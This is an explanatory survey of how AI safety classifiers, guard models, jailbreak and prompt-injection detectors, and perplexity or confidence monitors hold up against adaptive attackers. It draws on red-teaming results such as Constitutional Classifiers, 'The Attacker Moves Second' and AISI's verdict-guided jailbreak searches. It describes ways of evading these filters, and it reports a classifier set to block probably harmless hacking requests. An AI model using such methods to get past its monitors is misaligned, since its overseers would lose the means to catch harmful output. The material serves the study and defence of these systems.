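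The theorem requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one input to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for sticker-like patches on images does not meet this requirement. The theorem applies most naturally to detectors meant to catch tampering with another model's inputs. It does not directly cover a safety classifier that judges whether a request is harmful, because that task is already classification.

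### Filters that are cheaper than the model

A filter in front of a chatbot examines every message, so it has to be fast and use little compute. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the filter decides quickly from a shallow analysis while the model behind it can reason at length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this imbalance can make filtering impossible.

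Their main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. The creator of such a puzzle can make it quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to solve it, and using more computers in parallel does not help much. The original version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who does not know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, square the result, and so on, t times. Someone who knows the primes p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

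With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, for instance, n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. The exponent 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. The solver gets the same answer after ten squarings. In a real puzzle the primes are so large that the solver cannot find them, and t can be in the billions.

Ball and colleagues consider a prompt that hides a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as ordinary text. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter cannot detect that it is there. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a way of producing harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The attacker does not need to query the filter, and needs to know only that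 the filter has less time than the model.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that existing models behave this way. The model in the proof checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and carries out the request inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The example is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a similar attack on a chatbot filter is.

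The size of the gap matters too. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state the theorem for a filter that runs in time t^ε when the model runs in time t, for some fixed ε below 1. If ε is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter takes a million. The gap is much smaller for a company whose filter is a language model one-tenth the size of its chatbot. The company could also pay for a filter as powerful as the chatbot, which the theorem does not cover. Ball and colleagues object that the company would then have to ensure the filter itself was safe, and might as well use it in place of the chatbot.

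Their other theorems change the assumptions:

| What the defender does | What the theorem assumes | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Screens prompts | The model shares a secret key with the attacker, and one-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| Screens prompts | The model has a public key that the attacker uses, and public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
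| Screens answers | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm can be very hard to recognise | All efficient ones, even some slower than the model |

Most of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They are a weaker assumption than time-lock puzzles, but the theorems that use keys apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker. A quantum computer could break the original time-lock puzzle, though researchers have since built others on problems that may resist quantum attacks.

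The theorem on screening answers is the furthest from present practice. Its proof constructs both the model and the measure of harm, so that recognising a harmful answer requires solving a puzzle. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem matters more for answers such as a complex business plan, whose harmful consequences may be hard to foresee.

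Ball and colleagues prove that no external filter has a guarantee that covers every possible model. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that developers must build judgment into the model itself. This conclusion is broader than their proofs support, because a filter could still block nearly all the attacks that people actually attempt on a particular chatbot.

### When a surrogate is good enough

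Many attackers cannot send a detector 100,000 queries, so they develop their attacks on a surrogate model. This can work because detectors trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn many of the same features. If the surrogate and the target have both learned that "winner" suggests spam, removing the word lowers both scores.

For linear detectors, geometry shows how much of an attack carries over. Let v be the list of the surrogate's weights and w the list of the hidden detector's, and let θ be the angle between them. If the attacker changes the content by a distance d in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, the hidden detector's score falls by

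d · |w| · cos θ,

where |w| is the length of w. If the weights point in the same direction, the hidden score falls as fast as it possibly could. At an angle of 60 degrees it falls half as fast, and at 90 degrees it doesn't fall at all.

Suppose a sender wants to get past the five-word spam filter but can only test messages on a surrogate filter with slightly different weights. Both filters start each message at 1 point and block it if it scores 5 or more.

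| | free | winner | urgent | meeting | thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden filter | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Surrogate | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The angle between these two sets of weights is only about 20 degrees, and both filters give the original message, with "free", "winner" and "urgent", a score of 10. Dropping "free" and adding "thanks" lowers the surrogate's score to 4, which is low enough to pass, but the hidden filter gives the new message a 6 and blocks it. If the sender also adds "meeting", the surrogate's score falls to 3 and the hidden filter's to 4, and the message passes both. A sender who cannot see the real filter has to aim well below the surrogate's threshold, which means changing the message more than if they could see it.

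In the spam experiments in Lowd and Meek's other paper, spammers who guessed innocent-looking words from public text had to add about four times as many words to get past the naive Bayes filter as those who had searched the filter at length for such words. For the maximum entropy filter, they had to add about 17 times as many. Spammers could use general knowledge of what spam looks like against both filters, but they had to learn a particular filter's quirks from the filter itself.

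An attack is less likely to carry over if it exploits quirks of the surrogate, or if the two detectors learned from different data or define the prohibited class differently. It can also fail to carry over between watermark detectors with independent secret keys, because their lists of green words are unrelated and an attacker can't infer one detector's word scores from the other's. For neural networks, no single angle describes how similar two detectors are, because the most effective change differs from one input to the next. The attack may therefore carry over for only some messages.

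Without any access to the hidden detector, the attacker also cannot tell which messages those are. Even occasional verdicts help a great deal. In the spam example, the sender would learn from one test message that dropping "free" and adding "thanks" was not enough, and from a second that adding "meeting" was enough.

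## How well do chatbot safety classifiers hold up against automated search?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer anyway. Some developers therefore add safety classifiers as a second barrier. An attacker then needs an input that evades the classifiers and still gets a useful answer from the model.

### Where the classifiers sit

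An input classifier scores the user's message, and an output classifier scores the model's answer. If either score reaches its threshold, the software withholds the answer and usually shows a standard refusal.

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier has to score the answer before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that updates its score after every token. The software cuts the answer off as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so the user can tell that the answer was blocked but can't see the score.

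The surrounding software has to work too. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, which made it appear that a participant had beaten the classifiers completely.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main concern was universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most requests in a field. A novice building a weapon would need many correct answers in a row and could not check them, so a trick that works once is of limited use. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process has about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. The calculation assumes that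 the steps are independent, which a real attacker might get around by trying again.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic used a language model without safety training to write many requests and answers in each category. Anthropic then translated and paraphrased them, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had another model invent new attacks. The classifiers are language models trained on this material and a large pool of harmless text. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

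Training the output classifier posed a particular problem. Each training example has one label for the whole answer, but the classifier has to give a score at every token. If z_t is its raw score at token t and σ converts raw scores into probabilities, the training software used

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_i), with the maximum over all tokens i up to t,

and penalised the difference between p_t and the label. The weight ω started at 0 and rose to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The second term matches how the system operates, because one score above the threshold ends the answer and the software cannot take that back. Training on that term alone would be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token would then get corrected.

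Anthropic first had people try to jailbreak a prototype. It invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none contained more than five answers at full detail.

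The prototype was too strict to use, however. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

The strongest reports also showed that a search can easily exploit the wrong target. A language model graded the answers against a list of expected facts, and many of the best-scoring answers scored well because they were long or covered related harmless material. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited this grader, which was also a detector and was easier to fool than the classifiers.

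Anthropic then trained a more permissive version of the classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, these classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

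These results come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human effort, but it refused nearly half of all traffic. The later version had an acceptable refusal rate, but its 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks that could not adapt to what the classifiers did.

A public demonstration came closer to an adaptive test. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

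Anthropic says the demonstration favoured attackers in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have updated them or investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### The 2026 successor

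Further testing found two kinds of attack that the first classifiers often missed. Both exploited the split between the classifiers: one checked the question and the other checked the answer, so neither checked the two together. These attacks also made the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two of them to difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from its usual 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. Disguising a request may therefore get the attacker a worse answer, but the gap between the two scores suggests that better disguises would weaken the answers less.

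The main remedy was an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front of it that checks every exchange and passes on only the ones it flags. A flag at this first stage does not cause a refusal, so Anthropic could set its threshold low.

In Anthropic's intermediate design, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 3, ten exchanges take 10 units for the first stage and 3 for the one passed on, or 13 in total. Sending all ten to the second stage would take 30.

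The final design replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give an example where a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Ball and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerned fast filters that work outside the model. A probe is even faster, but it uses computation the model has already done.

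A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm over a single odd one, so Anthropic trained its probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens each have a raw score of −4 and one has a score of 8. On its own, the score of 8 corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%.

The training also gives more weight to the passages that the probe rates as most harmful. A dangerous answer may begin with several harmless sentences, but the label "harmful" applies to all of it. With equal weights, training would push the probe to rate the harmless opening as harmful. Anthropic made each weight proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged score, so a passage with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3.

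On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The combination worked better than either alone because the two made different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its answers. The direct comparison of probes and classifiers doesn't test this claim, because it used about 7,000 exchanges that people had already written, none of them to fool a probe.

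Anthropic put each complete system it designed through a round of human red teaming with eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk flaws (queries) | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
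|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 (695,000) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 (226,000) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 (569,000) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 (198,000) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk flaw they found took 30 hours to discover, and no participant found an attack that made the system answer all eight questions.

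The clearest improvement is the lower compute overhead, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, in Anthropic's like-for-like comparison with the first-generation design. Anthropic describes the fall as 87%, but that figure is measured against the original rate of 0.38%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

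The evidence on robustness is weaker because there were so few flaws. If the first and final designs had been equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would still have appeared about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a result this favourable less than 5% of the time. These calculations assume that the queries were independent attempts, which they were not, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds.

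The bounty programmes also didn't attract the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although the paid participants had found none.

### What happened when researchers re-tested twelve defences

Anthropic's tests were unusual in allowing people to adapt their attacks over weeks. Most developers of defences for language models had tested them on fixed collections of old jailbreaks, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they re-tested twelve such defences. They attacked each one with whichever adaptive method seemed most promising, and also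 ran a contest with more than 500 people.

Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or email.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
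| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Succeeded in every case |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's inventors, for example, had reported 2% on the same kind of task where the adaptive attack reached 96%. The researchers found no measurable difference between attacks that worked against models with extra instructions and attacks that worked against models without them.

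The filters are the defenses most similar to Anthropic's classifiers. They did best in the sense that one of them, PIGuard, still stopped more than a quarter of the attacks. Many successful inputs looked harmless out of context, so a filter could not have caught them without also blocking a lot of harmless text. *The Attacker Moves Second* still recommends filters as one layer among several, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

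The study was about how developers should evaluate defences, and it does not establish how hard each one was to beat. The researchers deliberately allowed themselves a large computing budget and used different tasks for different defences, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. At least three of the four filters were small models of an older type, and Constitutional Classifiers were not tested. The automated search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a chatbot user would not normally see.

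Human attackers did better than the automated search. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while for every test at least one person in the contest succeeded. A developer who has run only automated attacks therefore has weak evidence of safety, even if the attacks were adaptive.

Withholding a classifier's scores makes a search harder but does not prevent it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The search used only the classifiers' flagged-or-not verdicts. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI used accounts that were exempt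 from bans, and so many flags would probably have got an ordinary account closed. AISI told both companies before publishing, and both have developed countermeasures.

This result shows that verdicts can guide an automated search even against chatbot classifiers, which are far more complex than the spam filters Lowd and Meek attacked using only verdicts. Before it, one could reasonably hope that the added complexity would make verdicts useless to such a search.

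### Should developers publish the weights of guard models?

Many companies cannot afford to build their own safety classifiers, so they use ready-made ones called guard models. Some are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it. A chatbot operator can therefore use such a guard without sending users' conversations to another company, but an attacker can download the same guard.

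Meta released the first version of Llama Guard, which classifies both prompts and answers, in December 2023. It published the weights so that researchers could adapt the model and develop it further. Meta argued that developers could not solve AI's safety problems alone and that shared tools would put smaller developers on a more equal footing.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. The model applies an operator's written policy to each message and explains its reasoning. OpenAI wanted operators to set their own rules and revise them quickly, without collecting examples and retraining a model. It acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could perform better, and that reasoning about each message may be too slow and expensive to use on everything.

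Openness also helps with testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* asks academic researchers to publish their code and make their defences easy for others to attack, because such attacks expose flaws. A company that buys access to a closed guard must rely largely on the vendor's own tests.

Anthropic, by contrast, withholds some information about its own classifiers. Sharma and colleagues describe the general approach but leave out certain details "to preserve system security". An attacker who downloads a guard model can see its scores and weights and query it without limit, unseen by the defender. Any weakness the attacker finds may affect every company that runs the same guard unchanged, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

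The 2025 study *STACK* partly measured how much an attacker gains from access to the actual target. Its attacks got past a set of safeguards 71% of the time when the attacker could query them and 33% of the time when the attacker had no access. An operator who installs an open guard without changes loses the protection of restricted access, because attackers can download the same model and query their own copy. An operator who retrains the guard on private data, or writes a private policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, may keep some of that protection, because the downloaded model then only approximates the deployed guard.

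*The Attacker Moves Second* tested four filters, and automated search beat Google's Model Armor, the only proprietary one, more than 90% of the time. The search also beat PromptGuard, whose weights Meta has published, more than 90% of the time, so keeping Model Armor's weights private did little to protect it. The attacker received scores in both tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well a closed filter that reveals only verdicts would hold up.

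A company that has no classifier gains some protection from an openly released guard, even if experts can beat it. The tradeoff between protection and exposure is different for a chatbot that could help someone make a weapon, because a determined attacker has more reason to run an automated search for ways past the guard on a private copy. Developers can also publish one guard and keep another private, as OpenAI does.

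Classifiers offer less protection when the chatbot itself is open-weight. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), users can then switch off any separate monitor and easily remove the model's trained refusals. Attackers therefore don't need to search for a way past the classifier.

### How much effort does a bypass take?

The effort needed to attack the best-defended systems has risen a great deal since 2024, though mainly for biological and chemical weapons. Other systems and topics remain easy to attack.

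AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, because a publicly known method worked. The second system took them more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expected a novice to need far longer, but it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

In data from a public attack contest, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be perfect). Resistance seemed to depend on how much effort the developer had put into defences, including separate classifiers. Companies direct that effort at particular topics. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for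 other harmful topics.

Hacking requests are harder to police than bioweapons requests because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. The pattern apparently continued with the next model, GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI found, but AISI expected to find more like them.

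For one collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI's testers unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. This access helps testers find flaws before criminals do, but it makes AISI's times a low estimate of how long an outsider would need.

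FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures the effort in money instead. In July 2026 it ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its toolkit would pay to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) give these results:

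| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 |

An attack on Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost $24. Parts of some successful attacks were already on public forums, and FAR.AI says other developers already use defences against every weakness it found.

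GPT-5.6 withstood FAR.AI's attacks, although AISI had broken versions of it within hours. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones and had the developer's help. Before launch, OpenAI had also fixed the flaws AISI reported. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is best read as the cost of a failed search, not as an estimate of what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

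Developers have run larger searches themselves. OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and those of outside testers.

Some of the resistance comes from blocking honest users' requests. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set the hacking classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider than for earlier models. Security professionals who test their clients' systems cannot use Fable 5 for much of that work. By September 2026 the company was releasing each model of this class in two forms with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card*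 (2026).

People also disagree about what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it.

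Estimates of the effort behind a jailbreak usually cover only the work of first discovering it. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy if the expert publishes it before the developer fixes the flaw.

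## Can uncertainty and anomaly scores still warn of attacks once attackers aim at them?

Safety classifiers check for harmful content. Uncertainty scores measure how uncertain a model's prediction is for an input, and anomaly scores measure how unusual the input is. Operators use these scores in the hope that even a new kind of attack will look unusual.

### What the scores measure

Predictive confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to its own answer. The classifier computes a raw score z_k for each possible label k, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

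p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), with the sum over all labels j.

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier picks the first label with 67% confidence. An operator might send every answer below 80% confidence to a human.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of t tokens, it is

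PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i) ),

where p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose has a low perplexity, and random characters have a very high one.

Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, or read the model's internal state while it processes the input.

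### Perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers showed that an automated search could find strings of gibberish that got chatbots to answer forbidden requests. Perplexity was an obvious way to detect them. Alon and Kamfonas (*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, 2023) generated 1,407 such prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000.

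A perplexity threshold alone would have caused many false alarms. Among about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English all raised perplexity. Many of these prompts were very short, while the attacks were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

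Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can also hide a garbled passage. If a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 garbled tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, its overall perplexity is only about 159. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore also measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens and flagged a prompt if any window's perplexity was too high.

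Jain and colleagues then ran an early adaptive test with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations. They had difficulty finding strings that were both effective and low in perplexity. The attack strings got past the plain filter almost every time, but past the windowed filter only 17% to 32% of the time, depending on their length. The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of harmless prompts, which they considered too many for a filter that blocks what it flags. They left open whether the filter was strong or the search methods of the time were weak.

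Better attacks soon followed. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan used adaptive attacks to get past every input filter they tried, including a perplexity filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a "de facto constraint" that attacks now have to satisfy. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in Google's tests, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

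Many attackers can write fluent prompts without a search. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 public jailbreak prompts on six open-weight models. They counted each prompt once for each model and each of five perplexity thresholds, so their 3,000 records cover only 100 distinct prompts. The perplexity score did not cross the threshold in any record, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. Nobody had adapted these prompts to the filter. They passed because perplexity measures fluency, and a harmful request can be fluent.

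### Disturbing confidence without causing errors

A classifier's confidence is useful if its wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. Suppose it gives four right answers with 90% confidence and one wrong answer with 60%. Discarding answers below 70% removes the error. If an attacker lowers the confidence of the right answers to 65% and raises that of the wrong one to 80%, the same threshold discards the four right answers and keeps the wrong one. The classifier still gets four out of five answers right, so monitoring its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

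Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attacker can corrupt the confidence scores of real image classifiers without lowering their accuracy. In one test, the attacker saw only the target's labels and prepared the image changes on ten surrogate models of the same design. The changes averaged about 2% of the brightness range. The target's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but its error rate on answers above the confidence threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 7% to 46%.

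When the attacker had full access to another classifier, almost all of the most confident fifth of its answers were wrong. Groups of classifiers that averaged their confidence resisted the attack somewhat better, and larger groups resisted it more.

These attacks need smaller changes than ordinary evasion because they do not have to push any image across a decision boundary. Their main weakness is that the attacker must know which answers are right or have another model that can guess them well.

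### Injection detectors that are confidently wrong

Prompt-injection detectors also return a probability, which an application may treat as a measure of safety. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether this is justified for three published detectors. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection and kept it fixed while testing other kinds of attack. In a "hijacking" attack, instructions hidden in a document change how the model responds, for example by making it answer in another language, without any harmful wording.

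| Detector | Threshold | Direct injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | Hijacking attacks missed | Average score of missed hijacking attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 55% | 14% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 0.004 | 53% | 1% | 69% | 0.002 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 0.021 | 84% | 8% | 97% | 0.004 |

The miss rate varied widely, but the detectors' average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was always at least 99%. This is partly because the thresholds were low. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, confidence is at least 99.6% on every miss. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds on average. With a more usual threshold of 0.5, the detectors would have missed even more attacks.

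Standard calibration checks can hide the problem. A score is calibrated if it matches how often attacks occur, so that about one in ten inputs scored 0.1 is an attack. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a low calibration error of 0.06, but a useless detector that scored every input 0 would have had an error of 0.07, because only 7% of the inputs were attacks. On the attacks alone, Biswas calculates an error of 0.91, which shows how little the score rose for real attacks, though even a well-calibrated detector can do badly when measured only on attacks, since some resemble harmless text.

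Many of the missed attacks would have caused harm. About 40% of the hidden instructions worked on two small chat models, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. Biswas found that the detectors reacted more to harmful wording than to an instruction where none belonged. A small automated search with access to the scores raised the larger Prompt-Guard-2's miss rate from 59% to 99% and ProtectAI-v2's from 65% to 87%. The search also broke many of the attacks, so only about one in six evaded the detector and still worked.

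Moving the threshold helps only if the score still ranks attacks above harmless inputs. ProtectAI-v2 gave a random hijacking attack a higher score than a random harmless document only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a different threshold would not fix it. A general-purpose language model that Biswas used as a judge ranked the attack higher 91% of the time. It still missed 80% of hijacking attacks because its threshold was too high, a problem that a lower threshold could fix.

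Sending uncertain cases to a human would not catch these attacks either, because the detectors do not give them uncertain scores. Distance from the original data also would not have predicted which attacks the detectors would miss. Biswas trained a simple classifier to tell the original attacks from each new kind, and it separated all of them almost perfectly, including the jailbreaks, which the detectors mostly caught.

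### Reading the model's internal state

A detector can also examine what happens inside the model that reads the text. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five such methods to the same test on two open-weight models. They used 2,000 injection attacks per model and 1,000 harmless inputs, and recorded whether the model followed each injected instruction. Qwen followed 800 and Gemma followed 569.

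The table gives the probability that a method scores a random attack above a random harmless input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it reads | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Whether attention moves away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
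| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Whether outside text resembles trusted instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Whether the input contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, while a subtler one may control the answer with little sign that the model recognised it. If so, a detector trained to recognise injections may do best on attacks the model would reject anyway. Attention Tracker, which measures how much the model relies on the outside text, best detected successful attacks on both models.

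The successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording, length or source, so the explanation is tentative. Gupta and Tembey used one prompt format and had to modify some of the methods. They had strengthened some of the attacks against the two models, but the attacker never saw the detectors' scores. The study therefore doesn't test Anthropic's claim that internal activations are hard for attackers to manipulate. It also doesn't report how many attacks each method would catch at a low false positive rate, which an operator would need to know.

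### An image index that abstains

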